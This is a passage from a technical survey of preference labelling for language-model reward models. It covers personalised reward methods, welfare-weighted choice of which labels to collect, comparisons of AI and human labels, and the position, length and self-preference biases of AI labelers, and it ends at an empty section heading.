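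In Bose and colleagues' tests, LoRe improved accuracy for new users on three datasets. With 9 answers each from simulated users with very diverse preferences, LoRe was right on 93% of comparisons and the pooled model on 86%. With 50 answers each from 20 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, LoRe was right on 66% and the pooled model on 60%. When the researchers used more labels to train the base rewards, LoRe improved to 67% and the pooled model to 64%. The largest gain came on PRISM, where new users gave only about 4 answers each and accuracy rose from 61% to 71%.

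Shenfeld and colleagues found that PReF beat a pooled model after five answers from a new user. It needed about 25 times fewer answers than training a separate model for each user. On PRISM, using more than six base rewards added little benefit. But learning PReF's base rewards requires many people to judge the same pairs, and PRISM participants almost never did. The researchers had language models play the participants and label the missing pairs, so these results concern simulated users.

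They also tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 choices, which the method used to learn their weights, and then 15 more between a standard GPT-4o answer and a personalised one. The volunteers chose the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The experiment did not include answers adapted to an average user, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from personalisation rather than from qualities that most people like.

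### How much do real users gain?

Later tests have found smaller gains for real people. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) repeated the PRISM comparison with a different base model and found no benefit from LoRe. Their method, VRF, represents each user by a probability distribution over preferences. When the base rewards relevant to a user disagree, it shrinks the predicted reward gap. VRF beat the pooled model by 1.4 percentage points.

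Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) used Chatbot Arena votes in *PerSPL*, with 12 labels from each new user. LoRe again did about as well as the pooled model. Their method, also called PerSPL, tries to get more information from each user's labels by adding unlabelled responses. It first trains a personal reward model and centres the two scores in every labelled pair on zero, which makes scores for different prompts more comparable. It then estimates how likely each user would be to choose a response with a given score. Responses with a very high or low probability become extra training examples, and the cycle repeats. PerSPL was 2.9 points more accurate than the pooled model.

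| Test | Labels per new user | Pooled model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two simulated users (Poddar and colleagues) | 2–8 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| 1,000 simulated users (Bose and colleagues) | 9 | 86.4% | LoRe 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries (Bose and colleagues) | 50 | 60.0% | LoRe 66.2% |
| PRISM (Bose and colleagues) | about 4 | 61.0% | LoRe 71.0% |
| PRISM (Lee, Kweon and colleagues) | a few | 60.2% | LoRe 59.7%, VRF 61.6% |
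| Chatbot Arena (Xu and colleagues) | 12 | 78.1% | LoRe 78.4%, PerSPL 81.0% |

Differences between base models may explain why the two PRISM tests disagree. Bose and colleagues used fixed features from a strong existing reward model, while Lee, Kweon and colleagues fine-tuned a general language model with only 0.6 billion parameters. The Chatbot Arena gain is also uncertain, because the test had only 571 comparisons and results varied by two to three points between runs. An existing reward model already reached 76.9% without training on these users.

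*SynthesizeMe!* (2025) supports the more modest estimates. It writes a description of a user from their past choices and adds it to the prompt. This improved trained reward models only slightly on PRISM and Chatbot Arena. On Chatbot Arena, the method could produce descriptions for just 18% of the training examples, because the users behind the rest had given too little data.

With about a dozen labels or fewer, the likely gain for a real user is a few percentage points at most. Simulated users benefit more because they apply a small set of criteria consistently. Real people may answer inconsistently or have preferences that these models have not learned.

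Personalisation may still improve the predicted probabilities. On PRISM, VRF reduced the expected calibration error from 8.4 points to 2.7. However, Lee, Kweon and colleagues compared VRF with an uncorrected pooled model, and rescaling that model's scores after training might have achieved much of the improvement.

### Choosing whom to ask

All these methods take the available labels as given. Developers with a limited budget can also choose whose labels to collect. A model may already predict some people's preferences well and others' badly, so collecting the same number of labels from each person may be less fair than it sounds.

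Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, proposed in October 2026 to choose each label by how much it would improve a measure of social welfare. An AI labeler first predicts every person's choice on every comparison, and the developers then replace some of its predictions with labels from the people themselves. Person i's utility Uᵢ is one minus the average squared error of the labels that represent them. A comparison that the person has answered contributes no error. The quantity to maximise is

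welfare = Σᵢ wᵢ × (Uᵢ + ε)^ρ / ρ

where wᵢ is the importance that the developers give to person i and ε is a small constant. With ρ = 1 and equal weights, this amounts to maximising average utility. Lower values of ρ give more priority to people whose preferences the labels represent badly, and a sufficiently negative ρ puts the worst-represented person first. Developers can also raise the weights of a chosen group. In the notation above, the gain from asking person i one more question is roughly

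expected reduction in error × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + ε)^(ρ − 1)

If two people have utilities of 0.77 and 0.90, and a new label would reduce the error equally for both, the label counts 1.8 times as much for the first person when ε = 0.5 and ρ = −5.

The AI labeler's error is unknown until the person answers, so the method estimates it from three other language models. If the AI labeler gives A a 90% chance of being preferred and the other models average 40%, the expected squared error is 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.49. If they also average 90%, it is 0.09. The method can therefore find confident predictions that are probably wrong, which a search for uncertain predictions would miss. At each step it picks the comparison with the largest estimated gain and updates that person's utility. Ding and colleagues prove that this one-at-a-time rule gives the best possible selection for the estimated welfare,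 though the estimates may be wrong.

The researchers tested it mainly on personas (written profiles of imaginary people with synthetic preferences) and replaced 20% of the AI labels with the personas' own. For personas from Africa, average utility rose from 81.9% to 90.4%, compared with 85.5% when the researchers chose the comparisons at random. For the worst-represented tenth, it rose from 77.1% to 87.5%, compared with 81.8% for random choice. Doubling the weight of a target group and setting ρ to −5 raised that group's utility by a further 4 points, while the overall average fell by 0.1.

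The researchers then trained policies on the resulting labels using DPO. In four collections of personas, replacing the selected 20% of AI labels achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement from replacing all of them. The best competing method achieved 50% to 59%. In absolute terms, the method's average utility was only 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than that competitor's.

The choice of welfare weights clearly changed who benefited in the labelled data but had little effect on who benefited from the trained policies. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues varied the weights, each measure of utility changed by at most 0.13 points for personas in the training data. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from finding the AI labeler's mistakes, regardless of whom they affected.

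A small human evaluation gave a similar result. Thirteen people ranked responses by how well they suited a persona. The policy trained with the selected labels had about the same average rank as one trained entirely on the personas' labels, though the latter came first more often (38% of cases, compared with 27%). Because the raters were judging on behalf of imaginary people, the experiment doesn't show whether the method would improve an assistant for the real groups that developers want to serve.

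## Can AI labels replace human labels?

Ding and colleagues replaced a fifth of an AI's labels with people's own and kept the rest. A developer who kept all of the AI's labels would save more. The case for doing so has three premises:

- AI labelers agree with people about as often as people agree with each other.
- That much agreement is enough to train a good reward model.
- Policies trained on AI labels are as good as policies trained on human labels.

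Researchers can test the last premise directly by training both kinds of policy and asking people which is better. The other two premises would then hardly matter for that task, but they are the reason to expect the same result on the many tasks where nobody has run the experiment.

### The founding comparison

Constitutional AI used AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness, so it never compared the two on the same task. Lee and colleagues made that comparison in work first released in 2023. They used datasets that people had already labelled, with 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and over 40,000 pairs each for helpful and harmless dialogue. PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, then labelled the same data. For each task, the researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then trained a policy against each. The reward models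 and policies all started from versions of the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

Human evaluators ranked the policies' summaries and helpful replies without ties. For harmless dialogue, they judged each reply separately because many replies were equally safe. The policy results in the table show how often each policy beat the starting policy or, for harmless dialogue, the share of replies that evaluators judged harmless. Reward model accuracy is pairwise accuracy on held-out human labels. Each cell gives the figure for AI labels first.

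| Task | Policy result | Adjusted for length | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 71% v 73% | 59% v 61% | 74.2% v 79.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 63% v 64% | 61% v 61% | 67.8% v 76.0% |
| Harmless dialogue | 88% v 76% | 91% v 78% | 69.7% v 72.1% |

In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. On harmlessness, the starting policy scored 64%, and the policy trained on AI labels did significantly better than the one trained on human labels.

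A win rate near 50% does not prove that two policies are equally good. The evaluation used about 2,000 prompts across all its comparisons. If 500 of them went to one comparison and each counted once, the 95% interval would extend about 4 percentage points either way. The researchers also chose the final version of each policy by having a language model judge four candidates and by reading a dozen examples themselves. Using an AI judge may have drawn the human-trained policy towards what an AI prefers.

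Length accounts for much of the improvement on summaries. Both trained policies wrote about 160 characters on average, compared with 132 for the starting policy, and evaluators tend to like longer summaries. When Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates at equal length, each policy's margin above 50% shrank by more than half.

### How often do AI labelers agree with people?

PaLM 2 Large matched the human label on 78% of the summary pairs where the annotator was highly confident. That is slightly higher than the 73% to 77% agreement between people that an earlier study reported for this dataset, but the pairs Lee and colleagues used were probably easier than average. With the best prompts, the AI's agreement with human labels was 69% for helpful dialogue and 72% for harmless dialogue.

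*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared human and AI labels against the same reference answer, the majority vote of three people on 500 pairs of responses. A fourth person matched the majority 62.7% of the time and GPT-3.5-Turbo matched it 60.5% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. In a small recent test in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), an AI judge also matched the human preference on most pairs, 41 of 57 (72%, with a 95% interval from 59% to 82%). People saw no difference in another 39 pairs.

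The first premise therefore holds reasonably well for ordinary English text, but it is weaker support for replacing human labels than it seems. If 85% of people prefer the same response on every pair, two people agree 74.5% of the time. An AI labeler that agrees with people at this rate sides with the minority on 15% of pairs, as the average person does. When one person sides with the minority on a pair, the next person probably won't, so a reward model can average out these errors. The AI labeler will usually give the same answer again, and its 15% may all involve the same kind of response. A reward model will learn errors that are repeated in this way.

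Agreement with human labels also varies with the size of the AI labeler. On summaries, it was 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large, 73.8% for PaLM 2 Small and 62.7% for PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

### How much agreement is enough?

Lee and colleagues also trained a summarising policy on labels from Extra-Small, a model the same size as the policy. These labels differed from the human labels on more than a third of pairs, and the reward model trained on them was only 66.4% accurate. The resulting policy still beat the starting policy 68% of the time, which was not significantly less than the 71% achieved with labels from the large model. For summaries of equal length, both figures were 59%.

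In another experiment, the same researchers had PaLM 2 Large label the summaries once with a simple prompt and once with detailed instructions and a request to reason first. Agreement with people rose only from 76.1% to 78.0%, but evaluators preferred the policy trained on the second set of labels 59% of the time, or 55% at equal length. This 2-point difference in agreement had a clear effect, although a 15-point difference had little effect in the earlier experiment. The two experiments tested too few policies to show how much agreement is enough.

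Whether AI labels can replace human labels may also depend on the training method. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) replaced 50,000 original labels from Anthropic's dataset with labels from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. In a small human evaluation, the policy trained on probe labels did worse than the one trained on the original labels when both used DPO, but better when both used IPO. DPO keeps widening the gap between the two responses, while IPO, a variant of DPO, aims for a fixed gap, so a wrong label does more harm under DPO.

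### Why less accurate reward models did as well

On all three tasks, the reward model trained on AI labels was 2 to 8 points less accurate than the one trained on human labels, yet the policy trained with it was as good or better. The held-out labels used to measure accuracy came from the same annotators as the human training labels, so part of the gap probably arose because the model trained on human labels had learned those annotators' habits. OpenAI and Anthropic had collected these labels, but Google's evaluators judged the policies and may not have shared those habits.

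In *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024), AI judges with no special training trailed ordinary reward models by 9% to 36% on the kind of comparisons that the reward models had trained on. The researchers then trained a language model to predict the human labels by reasoning. It beat the untrained judges by 9% to 31% on familiar kinds of comparison but by only 2% to 6% on unfamiliar ones. Much of what a model learns from a set of human labels therefore seems to be specific to that set.

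Lee and colleagues' evaluators may also have overlooked real differences between the policies, as people often do. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority of human annotators preferred a trained policy to its starting point on 50.7% of prompts and the reverse on 8.7%, leaving about 41% as ties. A panel of AI judges preferred the trained policy on 63.3% of prompts and the starting point on 13.3%, with 23.3% ties. People saw a difference less often than the AI judges, but excluding ties, the two groups favoured the trained policy about equally often (85% and 83% of the time). Lee and colleagues' evaluators could not declare a tie. If they had guessed on 41% of pairs, a true preference of 60% on the rest would have appeared as 56% overall.

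This could hide a small difference but not a large one, since the same kind of evaluation showed a difference between the policies trained with the two prompts. It also cannot explain the result for harmless dialogue, where the evaluators saw a clear difference in favour of the AI labels.

The remaining explanation is that a reward model's accuracy poorly predicts how well it trains a policy, as Razin and colleagues later showed in theory and experiment. In the two-prompt experiment, the reward model trained on the simple prompt's labels was 77.9% accurate and the other was 74.2% accurate, but the less accurate one produced the better policy. The AI labels were also soft, whereas the human labels were all-or-nothing, and pairwise accuracy measures only which response the reward model scores higher, not whether the gap between the scores is the right size.

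Home advantage and the weakness of accuracy as a measure together explain the results better than careless evaluation does. If so, the two sets of labels could have contained different information despite the equal win rates. The policies may have improved mainly in ways that both reward models easily learned to reward, such as writing fuller summaries. A harder task or longer training could then reveal differences that this experiment did not.

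### Scoring directly and combining labels

Lee and colleagues also tested direct RLAIF, which replaces the reward model with the labeler's own ratings, using Extra-Small as the labeler. The resulting summaries beat the starting policy's 74% of the time. They also beat summaries from the policy trained with a reward model based on Extra-Small's labels 60% of the time (56% at equal length). The researchers suggest that a reward model, besides going out of date, loses some of the labeler's judgement when it is trained to imitate the labeler.

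For helpful dialogue, direct scoring won 66% of comparisons with the starting policy. The rater and the starting policy were the same model with identical parameters, so a model can improve by learning from its own ratings, at least at the start. The win rates of 74% and 66% are slightly above those for human labels, but the experiments did not compare the two policies side by side.

Lee and colleagues found that adding AI labels to human ones did not help. A summarising policy trained with a reward model that used both beat the starting policy 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy based on human labels alone in the same test, and evaluators had no significant preference between the two. They suggested other approaches, such as using many more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and human labels afterwards. Later researchers have had more success by choosing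 which examples people should label.

### Did the feedback help, or the stronger model behind it?

These win rates measure improvement over a starting policy, so they also depend on how good that policy was. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) argues that many successes of AI feedback came from starting with a weak policy. Developers commonly fine-tuned a policy on demonstrations written by GPT-3.5 and then trained it on preference labels from GPT-4, so the policy learned from the better model only in the second step.

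To separate the effect of preference labels from that of demonstrations, Sharma and colleagues trained several open models on the same user prompts with and without the labels. In the standard procedure, a model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then learned by DPO from GPT-4's or Claude's preferences on the rest. This usually raised its win rate by more than 10 points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone. But a model that only imitated GPT-4's or Claude's answers, without preference labels, did as well or better in every case. When the stronger model supplied both the demonstrations and the labels, the labels added little or nothing.

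Their explanation is limited coverage, meaning that a weak student's own actions include hardly any excellent ones to reinforce. In a simulation with 100 possible actions, a strong teacher's actions ranked around the 80th percentile and a weak student's around the 40th. Preference labels on the student's own actions improved the student, but imitating the teacher worked better, even though the labels came from the true reward.

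The experiment also has a weakness, because GPT-4 or Claude served as teacher, labeler and final judge, and an AI judge may favour text that resembles its own. Sharma and colleagues warn against applying the result to human feedback. People compare answers more easily than they write them, so human comparisons can teach a policy things that human demonstrations do not. A language model, however, must read two full responses to compare them, which may cost more than writing one.

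The objection applies to part of Lee and colleagues' evidence. Their summarising policies first learned to imitate summaries written by Reddit users. After training on preference labels, evaluators preferred the policies' summaries to the users' about 80% of the time, whichever labels the policies had learned from. Better demonstrations might have achieved much of this gain without any preference labels. But a stronger labeler cannot explain the success of Extra-Small's labels, or of the helpful policy that learned from its own ratings.

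The objection also doesn't affect the comparison between AI and human labels, since both policies started from the same weak model. It does suggest that win rates over such a model overstate how much either kind of label adds today. Lambert writes that strong models now supply most demonstrations, because they write better answers at scale than most people can. A policy trained on those answers has less to gain from the same model's preferences. A company building the strongest model has no better model to imitate, so which labels it should use remains an open question.

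### Ratings and comparisons

The AI labeler rates responses in direct RLAIF and compares them in ordinary RLAIF. Bansal and colleagues tested whether ratings and comparisons agree. They had people and GPT-3.5-Turbo rate individual responses to everyday instructions on a scale from 1 to 7 and, separately, say which of two responses was better or whether they were equal. They then checked whether the response with the higher rating had also won the comparison.

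Ratings and pairwise comparisons agreed on only 41% of 500 pairs for people and 42% of 42,000 pairs for GPT-3.5-Turbo. With the same mix of wins and ties, they would agree on 33% and 38% by chance, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings barely predicted its own comparisons. Most of the conflicts involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The formats picked opposite winners on 14% of pairs for people and 9% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which also produced many more ties. Annotators' explanations suggest that they attended to different qualities in the two tasks. In one case, the people comparing two responses preferred the denser one, while those rating it marked it down for being dense and for not following the instructions.

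The choice of format also affected which reward model seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and one on its comparisons, and used each to choose the best of 64 responses. People then measured the results against answers from an older OpenAI model:

| How people evaluated | Gain from training on ratings | Gain from training on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing responses | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
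| By rating each response | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Comparisons look twice as good under one evaluation and slightly worse under the other. The claim that AI labels are "as good as human labels" is therefore clear only when it includes how people will judge. Lee and colleagues' evaluators ranked responses against each other, which should have put direct RLAIF at a disadvantage because it learned from ratings, but it still won. One likely reason is that averaging over the labeler's probabilities can give different scores to two responses that would both receive a 6.

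### Stronger labelers and harder tests

Later comparisons do not all favour AI labels more strongly than these early studies did, even though more capable models can now check facts and follow instructions more reliably than the obsolete models the early studies used.

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained policies with DPO on labels from either GPT-4o or people, using two of the same data sources as Lee and colleagues. On Reddit summaries, the win rate over the starting policy was 59.2% with GPT-4o's labels and 60.2% with human labels. On Anthropic's dialogue data, it was 49.2% with GPT-4o's labels and 55.7% with human labels, so the AI labels brought no improvement. GPT-4o had agreed with the human labels almost as often on dialogue (75%) as on summaries (79%), which is further evidence that an agreement rate does not predict how well the trained policy performs.

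Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model, judged these contests. The human labels may also have been unusually clean. Reward models in the study eventually predicted about 90% of the held-out dialogue labels, while Lee and colleagues' models, trained on human labels from the same source, reached 72% to 76%. The comparison may therefore show how GPT-4o performs against careful annotation rather than ordinary crowdwork.

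The care that people take can matter more than the fact that they are people. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had annotators or language models check existing preference pairs, then measured how much the checked data improved a reward model's average score on public benchmarks. Checking by a group of language models added 0.1 points. Checking by people added 2.3. A second experiment varied what the annotators had to work with:

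| What the annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and two responses | 0.4 points |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what to look for | 1.1 points |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict protocol | 3.2 points |

People working unaided did only 0.3 points better than the language models, a smaller gap than the differences of up to 0.6 points that the researchers found between the batches of data before anyone checked them. The large gains came when annotators looked up facts and had a language model run the code, but made the final decision themselves. Showing the AI labelers similar examples that people had already checked added 0.9 points. These experiments measured benchmark scores, not trained policies, and the researchers acknowledge that the AI labelers' own limits may explain their poor results. Still, the most valuable "human" labels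 in this study came from people working with AI, so developers are not quite choosing between the two.

Tools can also make an AI labeler more accurate. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) used language models to compare the paths of an agent searching for a goal on a grid. Open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters labeled the paths poorly, mainly because they could not count how often each path reached the goal. GPT-4.1, which wrote a short program to count them, was right on all 100 pairs in a test. Unlike this task, most questions of preference do not have a correct answer that a program can find.

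The direct policy comparisons above all use English summaries and conversations, so they are weak evidence for other languages and specialised fields, but developers use AI labels there anyway. *TaP* (2025) uses language models to label a Chinese preference dataset by scoring pairs of responses on four qualities, which count equally in the final label. The paper notes that a medical application might need to give more weight to correctness. Someone has to choose these weights, and an AI labeler can apply them consistently even if patients or doctors would have chosen different ones. For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues recommend treating labels from carefully trained human experts as the standard.

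### What developers use

According to Lambert, academic studies usually find that AI preference labels perform about as well as human ones, yet leading AI companies still treat their human preference data as an important competitive advantage. He knows of no study of the best balance between the two across a broad range of tasks. He mentions that human data might give finer control over how a model behaves in a real product, but nobody has published a test of this. He advises starting with AI feedback and expecting to add human feedback as a project grows.

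Outside observers can rarely check how companies label their data. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' published documents, describes how Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2. Meta combined its own human comparisons with public datasets from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and used the strength of each annotator's preference to set how far apart the scores for the two responses should be. The survey found no such information in the follow-up work. A company that doesn't publish these details may be using human labels heavily or may have replaced them.

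More open developers often combine human and AI feedback. NVIDIA has used both for its Nemotron models, by Lambert's account. *RightDiff* (2026), a method for training reward models that explain their verdicts, uses a large language model to analyse pairs from public datasets. It discards any analysis whose verdict contradicts the dataset's existing label, so the AI supplies the reasons but cannot change the label. Some of those labels needed no judge, because one set of programming comparisons was made by putting bugs into working code and marking the correct version as better.

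Since late 2024, developers have also increasingly used AI feedback to grade responses against rubrics, a use that does not replace pairwise labels. A rubric is a list of criteria written for a particular prompt, which an AI grader checks one by one during reinforcement learning. In Lambert's example, a user asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and adds looser criteria such as engaging language. An AI can count artefacts reliably, but it is still a matter of preference whether the language is engaging and how much that should matter relative to the other criteria.

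## Random error and systematic bias in AI labels

Human and AI labels can produce equally good policies but contain different kinds of error. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI preference data have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of noise but not of bias.

Suppose people prefer response A to response B 70% of the time, and careless slips reverse 20% of the labels at random. A then wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of the labels. The reward gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49, but A stays ahead. The slips roughly triple the number of labels needed to show that A is ahead. Anyone who knows the rate of slips can recover the original 70%.

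Now suppose an AI labeler adds 0.5 to the reward gap in favour of the longer response. On one pair, people slightly prefer the shorter response, so the true gap for the longer one is −0.3 and people should choose it 43% of the time. The labeler's gap is +0.2, so it chooses the longer response 55% of the time. With 20 labels from the AI, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.7 to 1.1, which includes the true value. With 1,000 labels, the interval narrows to between 0.08 and 0.32 and no longer includes the true value, because collecting more labels doesn't reduce the labeler's bias.

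This labeler could still agree with people on most pairs, because the bias reverses only the pairs where people prefer the shorter response by less than 0.5. But a policy can still exploit the bias. With β = 0.1, an extra 0.5 of reward multiplies the odds of the longer response by about 150. Adding a few human labels barely helps. If people supplied 5% of the labels, the longer response would still win 54% of the time. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that such mixing does not generally correct the bias, though statistical methods covered in a later section can.

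Several known biases have roughly this form:

labeler's gap = true gap + b₁ × position + b₂ × length + b₃ × authorship

Position is +1 if A comes first and −1 if B does. Length is +1 if A is longer and −1 if B is. Authorship is +1 if only A comes from the labeler or a related model, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ measure the biases and in practice vary from pair to pair.

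### Are AI labels really low in noise?

An AI labeler usually gives the same verdict on the same pair each time if developers set its temperature to zero, which makes it choose its most probable output. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 16 language models judge the same pairs several times at this setting. On a scale where 1 means a model agrees perfectly with itself, the models averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons judged by experts, and 0.91 on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. In earlier work they cite, models repeated over 95% of their verdicts at temperature zero but as few as 70% at temperature one.

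A model can label consistently without labeling accurately. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent model, at 0.992, yet it chose the response in one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased labeler. Asking a labeler this consistent the same question again gives almost no new information.

AI labelers often make the same errors, so asking a different one helps less than one might hope. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve labelers with human judgements of 2,205 response pairs in seven languages. The five best labelers agreed with each other more than with people (0.46 against 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When one of the five was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, compared with 38% overall. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best single labeler. Each pair had only one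 human label, so some of these shared errors may be cases where the annotator held a minority view. But *LLMAdBench* (2026) also found that a majority vote of eight AI labelers was less accurate than one 8-billion-parameter labeler trained on human preferences.

### Position

AI labelers often favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Some models favour the first position and others the last, and the strength of the bias varies widely. In Norman and colleagues' tests on MT-Bench, the share of wins for one position differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 9.4 for DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which might have affected these figures.

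A labeler can choose the first and second responses about equally often and still give many unstable verdicts, because errors towards each position cancel. Norman and colleagues also swapped the two responses and counted how often the verdict changed. The median was 9% of pairs on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate was 8% on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench. In Mikhailov and colleagues' tests, which allowed ties, labelers kept their verdict after a swap 65% of the time on average, and the best labeler kept it 87% of the time.

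The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average, as Lee and colleagues did. If coming first adds b to a response's gap, then

gap with A first = true gap + b

gap with B first = true gap − b

and the average is the true gap. For a true gap of 0.4 and a bias of 0.6, the labeler gives A a 73% chance in one order and 45% in the other. The average of the two probabilities is 59%, close to the correct 60%. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove that judging both orders separates preference from position bias, while one order alone cannot. Their proof assumes that position is the labeler's only bias and always has the same strength.

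Asking the labeler twice, with the order of the responses swapped, doubles the cost, and it helps less when the labeler returns only a choice. If the labeler picks whichever response comes first both times, its preference is weaker than its position bias, but we can't tell which response it prefers. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that the two verdicts on such a pair name opposite responses, so if one is right the other is wrong. Swapping can therefore show that a label is unreliable, but not which label is correct.

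Position bias is probably the least dangerous of these biases for training a reward model. The reward model scores each response separately and has no information about the order in which the AI labeler saw them. If developers shuffle that order, the bias favors good and bad responses equally often and acts like random noise.

Shuffling responses does not help with other kinds of order, such as the order of the criteria in a rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings from a fixed order with rankings from a balanced set of orders. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased model it tested, the top-ranked response changed for 21% to 38% of prompts, so best-of-N sampling would have returned a different answer for those prompts.

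### Length and style

Longer responses are often better because they are more complete, so preferring them is a bias only when the content does not justify it. Comparing AI labelers with people on the same pairs gives a rough test of this bias. Mikhailov and colleagues found that AI labelers chose the longer response 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people. When they judged overall quality, this gap disappeared for responses within 25% of each other in length and reached 9 percentage points when one response was at least twice as long.

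Other measurements conflict, even for the same models. Norman and colleagues tested 21 models and found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of them, with every value below 0.011. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five of those models on pairs in which one response contained added filler. On its scale, where 0 is neutral, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.40, both strong preferences for the padded response. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, a mild preference for the concise one.

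The test with added filler is more informative because it changes length without adding useful content. The near-zero correlations are also hard to explain, because if people favoured longer responses on MT-Bench, a labeler that usually agreed with them should have too. But the bias can be mild. In a third test, in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the longer response won 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons.

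Developers can balance the training data so that longer responses do not win more often, or subtract an estimated effect of length from the reward. Either method can overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several recent reward models whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, and found that these models tended to prefer concise wrong answers to longer correct ones. Length is one of several features that correlate with quality without causing it, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting for one can push the policy towards another, such as a confident tone.

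### The labeler's own writing

A model's training shapes both how it writes and what it rates highly, so an AI labeler may prefer text like its own. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve pairings of a labeler with responses from its own model or model family. In nine of them, the labeler favoured those responses by 5 to 11 percentage points more than expected from the choices of people and unrelated labelers. The effect was strongest for overall quality and naturalness, and weakest for safety. Labelers did not always favour other models in their family. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.

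Tests of self-preference can easily overstate it, because a labeler that cannot solve a problem will often accept wrong answers from any source, including itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates this effect from self-preference by comparing how labelers treat their own answers and those of similarly capable models. This reduced the measured self-preference by an average of 98.8% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of eleven models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

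In ordinary RLAIF, both responses usually come from the policy, so the labeler can't favor one for being its own work. It can still favor the response closer to its own style, and the policy will then gradually adopt that style. Using a labeler from another model family avoids the most direct form of this bias but not errors that the families share. In Mikhailov and colleagues' tests, labelers from different families agreed about as much as labelers from the same family.

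The bias can also pass from one model to another through training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of a small "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against each other. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate under both teachers. If each student won 62% of contests judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other, the score would be 24%.

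The score was 23.6% for the Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, and 27.9% for the larger Qwen 2.5 14B students. It was close to zero for the students of GPT-4o and Llama. All the high scores involved Gemini, so leakage may depend heavily on the models. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it also depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

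| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

When the teachers supplied only preference labels for DPO training, the leakage score was 5.2%, much lower than when they supplied written answers. This is reassuring for RLAIF, but developers often get both demonstrations and labels from the same model and then use that model to judge the results. In that case, a high win rate is weak evidence that people would prefer the new policy.

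Leakage is also hard to notice. The judges did no better than guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to identify their own students' answers. A small classifier trained for the task recognised which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the answers contained traces of the teachers. Rewriting the answers' style to remove those traces reduced the leakage score for Qwen students of GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and rewriting their formatting reduced it to 9.8%.

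The researchers also tested remedies on human-labelled pairs in which one response came from a model related to GPT-4. GPT-4 wrongly chose the related response 17.8 points more often than it wrongly chose the other. Prompting it differently did not help, and having it reason first reduced the difference only to 15.6. Adjusting its scores with a separate held-out set reduced the difference to 7.3, but this requires extra data.

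### Overconfident labels

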